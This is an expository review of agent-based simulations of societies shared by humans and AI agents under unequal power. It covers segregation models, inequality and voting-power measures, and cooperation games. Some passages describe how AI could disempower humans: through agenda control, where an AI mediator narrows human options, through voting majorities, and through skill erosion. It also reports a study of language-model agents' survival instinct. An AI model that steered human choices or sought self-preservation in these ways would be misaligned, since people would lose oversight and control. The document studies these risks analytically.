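# Agent-based simulation of societies shared by humans and artificial agents under unequal power

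## Agent-based simulation and its use for societies of humans and machines

Agent-based simulation is a way of studying a society by building a small artificial one in a computer. A modeller writes rules for individual actors, lets them interact for a number of rounds, and then examines how unequal the society has become, how much its members cooperate and how many are still alive. Epidemiologists use the method to follow infections, and economists use it to study markets. Some researchers now apply it to societies of humans and machines in which either the humans or the machines have a lasting advantage in resources, information, speed, permitted actions or control of the rules.

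Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, date the first social-science doctoral thesis to use computer simulation to about five years after the ENIAC, the first programmable computer, began operating after the Second World War. Complexity science, which took shape in the mid-1980s and studies how simple rules produce intricate patterns, turned agent-based models into a general framework. The latest wave of simulations followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In these simulations, the actors' decisions are made by a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it.

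Modellers use the word "agent" for any actor in a simulation, such as a shopper or a bacterium, while AI researchers use it for software that acts on its own. Below, an *artificial agent* is an actor that represents a machine, whatever program drives it. A *language-model agent* is an actor whose decisions come from a large language model, and it may represent a machine or a person.

### The parts of a model

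Macal (2018), in *Tutorial on Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, lists three elements of an agent-based model: the actors with their attributes and behaviours, the relationships that determine who can interact with whom, and the actors' environment. Each actor follows its own instructions, and no central authority steers them towards an overall goal.

An actor has a state, meaning whatever describes it at a given moment: where it stands, what it owns, what it remembers. Its decision rule turns that state, together with what the actor can observe, into an action. In symbols, actor $i$ passes from one round to the next by

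$$x_i(t+1) = f_i\big(x_i(t),\, o_i(t),\, \varepsilon_i(t)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the state, $o_i$ is what the actor observes of its neighbours and surroundings, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random draw, and $f_i$ combines the decision rule with the consequences of the action. The small $i$ on the $f$ matters a good deal for mixed societies. Different actors may follow different rules, so one program can hold a slow human who sees only the next street and a fast machine that sees the whole town.

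The modeller must also decide the order in which actors move. If two actors reach for the last unit of food, the one whose turn comes first gets it, so a seemingly minor detail of the code can give some actors an advantage. Chance may enter at the start, when the program places the actors at random, or at every decision. Either way, a single run gives only one of many possible results, so the modeller repeats the simulation with new random numbers and examines the spread of the aggregate outcome, the property of the whole society that the study is about.

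### Seventy counters in a row

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling described an example that can be repeated by hand with 70 counters, 35 stars and 35 zeros, placed in a row in random order. A counter's state is its type, which never changes, and its place in the row. Its neighbourhood is the four counters on each side of it. A counter stays in place if at least four of these eight neighbours share its type. Otherwise it is "discontent" and moves to the nearest place where half its neighbours would match it, where it is inserted between the two counters already there. Counters near the ends of the row have fewer neighbours, and half of those must match. The discontented counters move in turn from left to right, and the rule takes no account of what the others will do later.

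In Schelling's row, 26 counters are discontent at the start. The star second from the left moves first. It passes six counters and stops between a zero and a star, where two of the four neighbours on each side are stars.

In this one step of the model, the star has left one neighbourhood with one star fewer and another with one more. It has also pushed some counters out of each other's range by squeezing in. Counters that were content can therefore become discontent without moving, and some that were due to move no longer need to. When the original 26 have had their turns, eight others are discontent. These move too, and then all movement stops.

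The row now consists of six solid blocks, of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 counters. On average, 81.5% of a counter's neighbours share its type, though the rule required only half, and 30 of the 70 counters have no neighbour of the other type. A row of alternating stars and zeros would also have met the rule for every counter. No instruction in the procedure refers to blocks. They result from the moves' effects on one another, and modellers call such a result emergent.

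Schelling then tried the same thing on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 counters and the other squares empty. He ran it twice from the same starting position, working through the discontented counters first from the upper left corner and then from the centre outwards. The two final maps were quite different, but both were strongly sorted. Other random rows of 70 gave him between five and eight blocks. In this model, then, the order of moves and chance determine the particular map but not whether sorting occurs. A modeller has to check whether the same is true of any other model.

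Schelling also tried limiting how far counters could move. When one type is a small minority, its members may have to travel a long way to find a satisfactory spot. Under the limit, a counter that found none within range could settle for three matching neighbours out of eight. This steered the movers into small clusters nearby, which then grew, and all of them ended up with the neighbours they required after less travel than under free movement. That result would be hard to guess from the rule, which sounds purely harmful to the counters.

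Schelling was mainly concerned with segregation by colour in the United States, and he said his model left out organised exclusion, whether by law or by force, and the economic process that separates poor from rich. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a set of reading notes, calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how American racial segregation arose. The omissions matter for a study of unequal power because every counter in the row has the same rule and the same reach, and none can keep another out. A modeller who wants one side to dominate has to add that to the model.

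Sugarscape, published by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in 1996, comes a step closer because it contains a resource that actors want. As Holme and Tsvetkova describe it, actors live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with two heaps of "sugar". Each actor looks at the squares it can see and moves to the one that suits it best. If actors care only about sugar, they gather where the sugar is. If they have further abilities and preferences, the model produces trade, borders and distinct groups. A modeller can also let some actors see further than others, or start them nearer a heap, and then see who ends up with the sugar.

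### Why simulate a mixed society at all?

A proper experiment on unequal power between humans and artificial agents would take a large number of societies, give artificial agents control of food, wages or law in a randomly chosen half, and observe the results over some years. Researchers can't run such an experiment on real societies, and if the question concerns future AI systems, those systems don't exist yet. Holme and Tsvetkova think the wish to do otherwise impossible experiments was perhaps the most common motive of early simulation researchers, and *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) still gives it as a reason for using agent-based simulation. Researchers have run experiments that mix people with bots, but the bots usually follow fairly simple rules and are very different from a machine that controls people's wages.

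Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-machine social systems* that one cannot study the people and the machines separately and add up the results. They distinguish three layers of difference. First, machines behave differently from people, which changes the outcome even when nobody knows that they are there. Second, people treat machines differently from other people, and machines also interact with each other. Third, merely suspecting that a machine is present can change how people treat one another. An agent-based simulation can represent all three layers if the modeller knows enough to write the rules.

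Tsvetkova and colleagues point to markets in which trading algorithms can raise efficiency, possibly at the expense of the human traders. A measure of efficiency for the whole market would show an improvement even if the human traders lost. When power is unequal, who gains is close to being the main question, and answering it requires a record of what happened to each participant.

### Individuals or averages

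The main alternative is to write a few equations for the whole population. The engineer Jay Forrester made a general method of this in the late 1950s under the name of system dynamics. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is a recent case that deals with humans and AI directly. It tracks four quantities: the mean viability of humans $H$, the developmental state of AI $A$, the legitimacy of governance $G$ and the burden of conflict $C$. The rate at which each one changes depends on the current values, as in

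$$\frac{dH}{dt} = F(H, A, G, C)$$

with no chance and no individuals. Such a model is cheap to explore. One of its exercises covers a grid of 35 by 35 starting values for $A$ and $G$, which makes 1,225 combinations, and a reader can hold the whole structure in mind.

A mean doesn't show who is worst off, and it leaves out information needed to predict what happens next. Suppose that 100 people have 5 units of food each and that a person needs 2 to survive the round. Everyone survives. If 20 people have 25 units each and the other 80 have none, the mean is still 5, but 80 people die. An equation whose only input is the mean would predict the same future for both societies.

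Equations can represent some inequalities between groups. The coexistence model includes an index of domination, which compares the advantage of AI with human viability and governance, so it does capture a gap between the two sides. A modeller could also write separate equations for rich and poor humans, but would have to decide beforehand which groups matter, and the groups multiply once people also differ in location, trade and contact with the machines. If the modeller simulates individuals instead, that decision can wait until after the run, when the actors can be sorted in any way the records allow. However, the modeller has to supply a rule for every kind of actor, and each rule is another possible source of error.

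### Three families of model

The simulations of mixed societies fall into three rough families, which differ mainly in where the decision rule comes from.

In *rule-based and evolutionary* models, the modeller writes the rules directly, as Schelling did. Many of these models borrow from game theory, the study of choices whose payoff depends on what others choose. An actor cooperates or cheats, collects a payoff and meets the next partner. In the evolutionary versions, strategies that earn more also become more common, because other actors copy them or because successful actors multiply. A critic can inspect and change every rule in such a model, but the rules representing humans may be only two lines of code.

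*Economic* simulations contain households and firms that trade in markets and cannot spend more than they have. The decision rule is often to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores how good each result is for the actor, though some modellers use rules of thumb or let the actors learn. The simulation's state consists of wages, savings and ownership. A machine can be either an actor or equipment that a firm buys in place of labour. In the second case, the power belongs to whoever owns the equipment.

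In *language-model* simulations, a language model chooses each actor's actions in place of a hand-written rule. At each turn the program describes the situation in words, the model replies, and the program converts the reply into a permitted action. Holme and Tsvetkova credit a 2023 study by Park and colleagues, which simulated a village of 25 such actors, with making the approach popular. The actors can bargain, promise and threaten in ordinary language, which no one could program by hand. But $f_i$ is now a trained network plus a prompt, so no one can read the rule directly. Often the environment is text as well. Li and Tao (2026) warn in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that small changes in a character's description in the prompt, the format of its memory or the order of turns can then shift the conclusions, and that researchers seldom measure how much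 results vary from run to run.

The families overlap. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), for example, puts a language model on Sugarscape's grid, here 30 by 30 squares. An actor sees the 5 by 5 area around it and can send messages a little further. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1, and an actor dies when its energy reaches zero. It can gather energy, share it, use 150 units to produce offspring, or attack another actor and take its energy. The prompt describes the surroundings and the available actions but does not set survival as a goal.

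### What does the language model stand for?

A starving actor on that grid could represent an AI system or a person. Masumori and Ikegami treat it as an AI system, because they want to know whether language models themselves tend towards self-preservation. Adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "You are a hungry villager", would turn nearly the same program into a simulation of people in a famine. Li and Tao confine their argument to simulations in which the model is a proxy for a human being.

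The two uses need different evidence. Where a language model stands for a person, researchers have to show that it decides as people do, including when the incentives change. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that believable dialogue does not establish a valid model of human decision-making, and a researcher who reads the transcripts can easily be misled.

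When a language model represents an AI system in a simulation, it doesn't need to resemble people, because it is an example of what is being studied. Three other doubts remain, and data on humans cannot settle them. The model might behave differently outside a game, with real tools and someone else's instructions. Its behaviour might also change with the wording of the prompt. Masumori and Ikegami made a check of this kind by repeating one of their experiments with a prompt that framed the situation as a game. Finally, a model from 2025 may not be a fair sample of the systems in question, which may be much more capable.

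Some studies fall between the two. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) has four language-model agents share a common resource for twelve rounds under unequal power, following a protocol that earlier researchers used with human players. Using that protocol suggests a comparison with people, but the stated motive is that such agents are being deployed in settings where power is unequal, which treats them as AI systems. A reader has to decide whether the claim is about people or about AI systems before asking whether the evidence supports it.

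*Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that language models are mostly a poor replacement for the conventional actors of a simulation and fit better elsewhere, for example in studies of human-AI interaction. That advice is harder to follow when simulating a mixed society, where something has to play the humans. One language model may well play both sides, and the only difference between a worker and the AI system that employs him may then be a sentence in the prompt. Such a run needs evidence that the model represents both the humans and the AI systems well. Without the evidence for the humans, the run can't support findings about people under powerful machines, because it shows only how some copies of a language model behave under other copies.

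## How unequal power is written into a model and measured

To make an actor stronger, a modeller has to give it a different value of some variable and let the difference last. Renaming the actor "ruler" doesn't change the results of a rule-based simulation. In a language-model simulation, the new name may affect how the model plays the actor, but not what the actor is able to do.

### Variables that make an actor stronger

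Actor $i$ has a state $x_i$ and observes $o_i$, as in the equation given earlier. The other symbols below are new.

| Advantage | Variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment or productivity | Starting stock $w_i(0)$ or output per round $a_i$, both part of $x_i$ | A machine harvests 3 units of food per round and a human 1. |
| Wider choice of actions | Set of permitted actions $A_i$ | Humans can switch machines off, and machines have no such action against humans. |
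| Moving last | Place in the turn order, which adds the others' moves to $o_i$ | A selling program sets its price after reading every rival's price. |
| Private information | Contents of $o_i$ | An employer knows the firm's profit, and each worker knows only his own wage. |
| Speed | Moves per round $k_i$ | A trading program places 100 orders while a human places one. |
| Copying | Growth rate $c_i$ | Machines double in number each round, while humans increase by 2%. |
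| Network position | Set of neighbours $N_i$ | All messages between two villages pass through one actor. |
| Control of the rules | A setting $\theta$ of the model that the actor may change | A human council sets the tax rate at the start of every round. |
| Exit | Payoff from leaving $v_i$ | A firm can move its machines to another town, but its workers cannot follow. |

Most of these take one line of code, but the effect isn't always what the modeller intended. Moving last, for example, can strengthen a machine in one game and weaken it in another. Suppose a human picks heads or tails and a machine wins by picking the same. If they choose at the same moment, the machine can expect to win half the time, and if it moves last, it wins every time. Now suppose they divide 10 units of food. The human makes an offer, the machine accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A machine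 that only wants more food will accept 1 unit, so the human keeps 9.

The option to leave can affect how agents divide what they produce, even if nobody leaves. Suppose a firm and a worker produce 10 units together, and the program uses a common bargaining rule that gives each side what it could get elsewhere plus half of the remaining gain. If neither could get anything elsewhere, each gets 5. If the firm could earn 6 in another town and the worker still has no alternative, the firm gets $6 + (10-6)/2 = 8$ and the worker gets 2. Both stay, so a log of their actions contains no departure to explain the worker's low wage.

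Control of the rules is probably the riskiest advantage to add to a model without care, because an actor can use it to gain the others. If ten actors start with 10 units each and one of them sets and collects a 50% tax, it takes 45 units from the other nine and owns 55% of all wealth after one round. It could then forbid exit or make itself the last mover, if the modeller lets it change those settings too. A study therefore has to list the settings the actor can change. It should also vary the advantages one at a time, since a dominant agent such as the boss or king in the shared-resource games may hold several at once, and a single comparison can't separate their effects.

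### Advantages that change sides

Several of the examples in the table favour humans. In a mixed society the likeliest human advantages are ownership, the ability to shut machines down, and law. If a human owns the machine that harvests 3 units and also harvests 1 unit himself, his income is 4 and the machine's is zero, although the machine is three times as productive. A legal rule that machines cannot own anything has the same effect throughout the model. (A later section deals with who owns automated capital.)

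Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept of "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence without any sudden takeover. On AI's side, they count copying, speed and gaps in regulation among the sources of advantage. A modeller can include both sets of advantages and examine which prevails, and when.

A permission can stay in the program after it stops giving the agent real power. Suppose the owner needs 2 units of food to survive a round. At first he harvests 2 himself, so he can switch off the machine and live. Later he harvests only 1 and depends on the machine for the other. The shutdown action is still in his set $A_i$, but he would starve if he took it.

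Copying can also shift the balance of power. A population that starts with 1 machine and 100 humans and grows at the rates in the table has 128 machines and about 115 humans after seven rounds. If every actor has one vote, the machines then hold a majority without any change to the rules.

Loss of skill leads to the same result more slowly. Park, Kim and Han (2026) model it in *The enrichment paradox* with two variables, human capability and delegation to AI. They assume that learning requires existing capability and practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. They calibrate the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and identify a critical threshold for the loss of capability. The model uses equations and has no individual actors, but the same mechanism can be used in an agent-based simulation. For example, a human with a skill of 1 delegates to a machine with a fixed skill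 of 0.6 because it is cheaper, and loses a tenth of his remaining skill each round he doesn't practice. After five rounds his skill is 0.59, below the machine's, even though the machine has not improved.

The program should record each advantage in every round and what an actor would give up to use it, not only who was stronger at the start.

### Shares and the Gini coefficient

The simplest measure of unequal power is a group's share of something valuable. If $H$ is the set of humans and $w_i$ is what actor $i$ owns, the human share is

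$$S_H = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the same formula serves for income, land or votes.

Many simulations report the Gini coefficient instead. It summarises inequality among all actors in one number, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 if one actor out of very many has everything. With $n$ actors and a mean of $\bar{w}$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2n^2\bar{w}}$$

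If four actors own 2, 2, 4 and 8 units, the mean is 4. The six pairs of actors differ by 0, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 4 units, which add up to 20. The formula counts each pair twice, so $G = 40/(2 \times 16 \times 4) \approx 0.31$.

Suppose the two actors with 2 units each are human and the other two are machines. The humans then own 25% of the total. If the humans and machines swap holdings, the humans own 75%, but the Gini coefficient is still 0.31 because it doesn't depend on which actors are human. A paper on unequal power between humans and machines that reports only the Gini coefficient therefore doesn't show which group owns more.

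The Gini coefficient also depends on whether machines count as members of the society, a problem that hardly arises in purely human models. Two humans with 5 units each have a coefficient of 0. Adding two machines that can own nothing raises it to 0.5 if they count as members, but leaves it at 0 if they count as equipment. Neither choice is wrong, but figures from papers that choose differently cannot be compared. The highest possible value depends on the number of actors (with four it is 0.75), so copying machines during a run also affects the coefficient.

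### Who can change a collective decision

Resources give an actor power only if it can do something with them. For collective decisions, one standard approach is to ask how likely a member is to be decisive, meaning that the result would have been different if this member had voted the other way. If every other member votes yes or no with equal chance, the probability for member $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\text{number of combinations of the others' votes in which } i \text{ decides the result}}{2^{n-1}}$$

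which political scientists call the Banzhaf measure.

In a hypothetical council with 100 votes, a motion needs 51 to pass. Artificial agents A and B hold most of the votes, and a human delegation that always votes as one holds 20.

| Votes of A, B and the humans | Human share of votes | Chance that the humans are decisive | Smallest groups that can pass a motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 31, 20 | 20% | 1/2 | A and B; A and humans; B and humans |
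| 50, 30, 20 | 20% | 1/4 | A and B; A and humans |
| 51, 29, 20 | 20% | 0 | A |

In the first row, any two members can pass a motion. A and B can vote in four ways: both no, both yes, only A yes, or only B yes. The humans decide the result in the last two cases, which gives the value of 1/2. If one vote moves from B to A, B and the humans together have only 50 votes, too few to pass a motion, so the humans decide only when A votes yes and B votes no. If another vote moves from B to A, A can pass or block every motion alone, and the humans can't affect any result even though they still have 20 votes.

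The coin-tossing assumption is doubtful here because two artificial agents that run on the same language model may almost always vote alike. If A and B never disagree, the humans are not decisive even in the first row, because their 20 votes cannot outweigh the machines' 80. The humans' influence falls from 1/2 to 0, even though each voter holds as many votes as before. A modeller should therefore compute the measure from the machines' recorded votes as well as from coin tosses.

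*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power* (2021) raises a different objection. When three voters with one vote each pass a motion 3–0 under majority rule, no single voter is decisive, because the motion would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had switched sides. Yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them exercised any power. The objection is sound when the question is who contributed to a result. For mixed societies, it is a reason to test the humans as a group as well as one at a time, since changing one human's vote may have no effect even when changing all their votes would reverse the decision.

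### RAND's model of eroding human agency

Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) uses social choice theory to apply this kind of reasoning directly to AI. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute. One of the central questions in social choice theory is how a group can arrive at coherent preferences or judgements from those of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Condorcet and Borda in the 18th century.

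The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, which in social choice theory usually means a set of members who get their way whenever they all prefer one option to another. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The last column of the council table lists the minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. In the council, the number of minimal coalitions falls from three to two to one, and the number that include humans falls from two to one to none. Minimal coalitions have two members until the last row, where the only one left has one member. Minimality matters because A and the humans together still form a decisive coalition in the last row, even though A is decisive alone. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider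 minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government and military applications. Such a requirement would achieve little if humans could meet it by belonging to coalitions that would be decisive without them.

They distinguish three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Two of them are disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions, and the enfranchisement of AI, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. For example, if four artificial agents join a committee of five humans that decides by majority vote, the humans still hold five of the nine votes and can decide alone when they agree. With five artificial agents, neither side has a majority. With six, the artificial agents can decide alone when they agree, even though all five humans still have their seats.

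The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI systems influence which options humans get to choose from. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) offers a voting rule that makes this easy to simulate, though the paper uses it for a different purpose. A mediator proposes a point, and in the simplest version each voter accepts it if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. If three humans have ideals of 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the status quo is 10, a human's proposal of 5 passes. But if an artificial mediator whose objective is a high number makes the only proposal, it can propose 9, and all three humans, who are the only voters, accept because 9 is closer to their ideals than 10.

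RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes agenda control as the subtlest of the three, because humans would not know about the options the AI left out. Agenda control is also the hardest to detect with coalition metrics. In the example, the same coalitions can pass a motion with either proposer. To capture it, a modeller would have to count a coalition as decisive only if it can both propose an option and pass it.

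The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, as in the last row of the council table. But a committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, which contains everybody, so every human has a veto. The end state therefore implies a loss of human agency only if the coalition excludes humans or makes them unnecessary.

Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible. Boudreaux's reasons, in the interview, are that AI systems would have to choose to give power back, that humans might have lost the skills to take it back, and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but a list of coalitions doesn't show human skills or the costs of removing AI. A simulation meant to test irreversibility needs variables for both, such as a skill level that decays, as in the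 delegation model above.

Researchers also have to find the coalitions that can bring about a result. A council's written rules show which groups can do so, but in a market or a village of language-model agents, a researcher would have to discover them by experiment, and 20 actors can form more than a million possible groups. Moon and Boudreaux hold that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decisions. That may be true of the definitions, but in June 2026 RAND was still developing its "agency audits", which would apply the approach to new AI models.

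### Richer and less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans lose influence compared with AI, even though their standard of living may rise. In absolute disempowerment, humans' own position deteriorates, in the worst case until they cannot meet basic needs. They apply the distinction to culture and the state as well as to the economy.

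One argument starts from two ways people keep large systems serving their interests. They exercise explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy, and they benefit from being needed, because a system that cannot run without human workers has some reason to keep them alive and willing to work. Both can weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. Rentier states are a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes and so has less reason to listen to them, though it can still pay them generously.

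A small calculation shows how relative loss can become absolute. Let total income be 100, of which humans receive 80. Later total income is 1,000 and humans receive 200. They are two and a half times as rich, and their share has fallen from 80% to 20%. As long as everything they need becomes cheaper or more plentiful, this could be a comfortable life. But suppose that all income goes to bidding for 100 plots of land. Humans at first get 80 plots at a price of 1, and later they get 20 plots at a price of 10. If they need 40 to feed themselves, they starve on a record income. (A model that leaves out scarce goods cannot produce this result, whatever its other settings.)

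People can lose influence even when nothing is scarce. If a machine decides how much food people get and gives them more each round, their income rises but they have no say in the amount. A graph of income would look the same if people had voted for the increases themselves. To tell the two societies apart, a modeller has to find out what would happen if people wanted something else.

### Testing the measure

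A measure of human influence must change when that influence changes, but not merely because output or agreement does. Modellers can check this before running the main experiment because they control the program. The measure should fall if they remove the humans' veto while holding output constant, and stay the same if they double the machines' harvest without changing anyone's influence over decisions.

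The share of votes fails the first check, as the council shows, and human income fails the second if humans receive any part of the harvest. Agreement between humans and machines is easier to mistake for human influence, because it sounds like success. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* reports a simulation with an "alignment" metric, which tracks how closely the agents' behaviours converge toward common goals. This is a reasonable way to study whether a society holds together, but it would be a misleading measure of human influence because it would also rise if the humans gave up and copied the machines.

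Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have for decisions, and how wide the AI's authority is. Override rates are easy to record in a simulation, but they would also fall if the recommendations improved. One remedy is to plant bad recommendations at a known rate and count how many the humans correct.

A more general method is to change what the humans want and see whether the collective result follows. The modeller runs the simulation twice from the same starting position with the same random numbers, alters only the humans' wishes in the second run, and records the difference:

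$$I_H = |Y(\text{new wishes}) - Y(\text{old wishes})|$$

where $Y$ is the collective result. Return to the three humans with ideals of 4, 5 and 6, and raise each ideal by 2. If the middle human makes the proposal, the result goes from 5 to 7, so $I_H = 2$. If the artificial mediator makes it, the result is 9 both times and $I_H = 0$, with three human votes in favour on each occasion.

$I_H$ measures the humans' influence, not their satisfaction. A mediator that proposed 5 in every run would please humans with the original ideals, but their $I_H$ would still be zero. The value of $I_H$ depends on which wishes the modeller changes and by how much, so one pair of runs isn't enough. When researchers cannot repeat the same random draws, as is often the case with language-model agents, they need many runs under each set of wishes to separate human influence from noise.

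## Rule-based models of mixed human and machine populations

Many rule-based studies of humans and machines use evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies become more common. In the versions based on copying, actors play a game, then one actor compares its payoff with another's and may adopt that actor's strategy. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times.

### Playing, comparing and copying

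The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The textbook chapter *Part II. Our first agent-based evolutionary model* describes a version in which two people have $1,000 each and can either keep it or transfer it to the other, which doubles it. If both transfer, each ends up with $2,000. If both keep, each has $1,000. If only one transfers, that person has nothing and the other has $3,000. Each person ends up with $1,000 more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both are poorer if they both keep it than if they both transfer it.

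Transferring is cooperation and keeping is defection. Game theorists write $T$ for the payoff of a defector who meets a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for a cooperator who meets a defector. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if $T > R > P > S$. Many models use a special case, the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the partner a benefit $b$, so that $T=b$, $R=b-c$, $P=0$ and $S=-c$. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, these are the payoffs of the textbook's game in thousands of dollars, after subtracting the $1,000 each player started with.

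Now let actor A, with payoff $f_A$, look at actor B, with payoff $f_B$. In many models A copies B's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the intensity of selection, which determines how strongly people respond to differences in success. If B earns 1 unit more than A, the probability is about 0.525 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.99995 for $\beta = 10$. If B earns 1 unit less, A still copies with probability 0.475 in the first case but almost never in the second. At low $\beta$, then, people change their behaviour nearly at random, and it matters a lot whom they happen to look at. At high $\beta$, payoffs decide. The value of $\beta$ means nothing without the unit of payoff: if the modeller counts in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, even $\beta = 0.1$ makes people copy a richer neighbour almost every time.

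In a population where everyone plays with everyone, defectors receive the same help as cooperators but give none. They earn more, others copy them, and cooperation dies out. The question for a mixed society is whether machines can prevent this.

### Helping everyone or only cooperators

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of helpful machine. Its model has $N$ humans, who can switch between cooperating and defecting, and $M$ artificial agents, whose behaviour is fixed. "Samaritan" machines help everyone. "Discriminatory" machines help only cooperators, whom they always identify correctly. The humans pick their role models at random from the whole population, including the machines.

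In a population of 100 humans, 10 of whom cooperate, and 20 machines, a human defector observes a randomly chosen member. If the machines are Samaritans, he sees a cooperator with probability 30/120, because the machines count as cooperators. If they are discriminatory, the probability is only 10/120, because they defect against defectors and so show him no new behaviour to copy.

Discriminatory machines improve cooperators' payoffs relative to defectors' more than Samaritan machines do. Samaritans help both kinds of human equally, and a defector earns about 1.02 more per partner than a cooperator. With discriminatory machines, the defector's lead shrinks to 0.68, and if the benefit is 10 instead of 2, cooperators earn 0.60 more than defectors. In a very large population with discriminatory machines, the cooperators' lead is $\alpha b - c$, where $\alpha$ is the machines' share of the population,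 $b$ is the benefit and $c$ is the cost of cooperating. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors once $\alpha$ exceeds $c/b$.

Booker and colleagues derive a formula for how much of the time the humans spend cooperating in the long run. For 100 humans, 20 machines and $c=1$, it gives these values:

| Benefit $b$ | Intensity $\beta$ | Cooperation with Samaritans | Cooperation with discriminatory machines |
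|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 10 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Booker and colleagues conclude that Samaritans promote more cooperation in slow-moving societies (low $\beta$) and discriminatory machines in fast-moving ones (high $\beta$). The table is consistent with this, but it shows that the effect also depends on the benefit. Twenty machines of either kind fail to promote cooperation at $\beta = 10$ when the benefit is small, and both kinds promote it at $\beta = 0.1$ when the benefit is large.

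For very large populations, the preprint also gives the share of Samaritans above which every human ends up cooperating. Its general expression reduces to $1-e^{-\beta c}$, which is 9.5% at $\beta=0.1$ and 63% at $\beta=1$. The simplified formula printed below it contains an algebraic slip and gives 48% and 27%, which would mean that Samaritans work better as selection becomes stronger, the opposite of the main finding. The general expression is the right one. (The work came out of a five-day workshop in June 2023.)

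Booker and colleagues also placed the actors on a 50 by 50 grid, with 30 runs per setting, and on networks of 1,000 actors in which a few have very many links, with 200 runs. Samaritans again produced high cooperation at $\beta=0.1$ and hardly delayed complete defection at high $\beta$. However, an actor's score on a network is the sum of its payoffs from all neighbours, whereas in the fully mixed population it is an average. The same $\beta$ therefore selects about four times as strongly when an actor has four neighbours, so the settings are not quite comparable. The researchers did not test what happens if the machines occupy the best-connected positions, which they expect could change the outcome drastically.

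### Only the humans adapt

These machines have an advantage that the model doesn't present as power. A Samaritan that loses a unit to defectors in every encounter is still a Samaritan after 100,000 steps, while a human with the same losses tends to stop cooperating. Discriminatory machines also know their partner's choice before they make their own, and they lose nothing extra by punishing. Whoever sets the machines' strategy can therefore shift the behaviour of the whole human population, but the humans cannot change that strategy. The same mechanism works against cooperation if the machines always defect, which Booker and colleagues include as the "malicious" case.

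*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* separates the question of how cooperation emerges among selfish agents that all learn in the same way from the question of how to design an agent that can cooperate with others who may be different. Treating the machines' behaviour as fixed is sensible for the design question, since a company or government might want to know which behaviour to program, but it is a poor way to study whether humans would keep their influence in a mixed society, because it already assumes that they would not.

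The role-model effect also depends on people copying a machine as readily as a person. Booker and colleagues allow for a separate $\beta$ towards machines, and laboratory experiments suggest that the difference is real. Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies and found that people behave less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards humans. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, only "fair" agents, not selfish or fully cooperative ones, drew as much cooperation as humans did.

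### Three ways to control the machines

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) leave out the role-model effect. Each of their 1,024 human players has a probability of cooperating, which their descendants inherit. High scorers leave more descendants, and a small share of the inherited probabilities mutate. Machines leave no descendants, so no human can acquire a machine's behaviour. Hintze and Adami ran each setting for 10,000 generations and repeated it 100 times.

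The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. Five players can each put 1 unit into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by a factor $r$ and divides it equally among all five, including those who contributed nothing. A player gets back $r/5$ units for each unit they contribute, so they lose by contributing when $r$ is below 5.

Hintze and Adami replace some of a player's four neighbours with machines and compare three ways of controlling them. An institution can require the machines to contribute, the player can set their probability of contributing, or the machines can copy the player. Suppose that $r=3$, two of the four neighbours are machines and the two human neighbours contribute nothing. The player's payoffs are then:

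| Control of the machines | Player contributes | Player keeps the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Machines must contribute | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Player sets the machines to contribute | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Machines copy the player | 0.8 | 0 |

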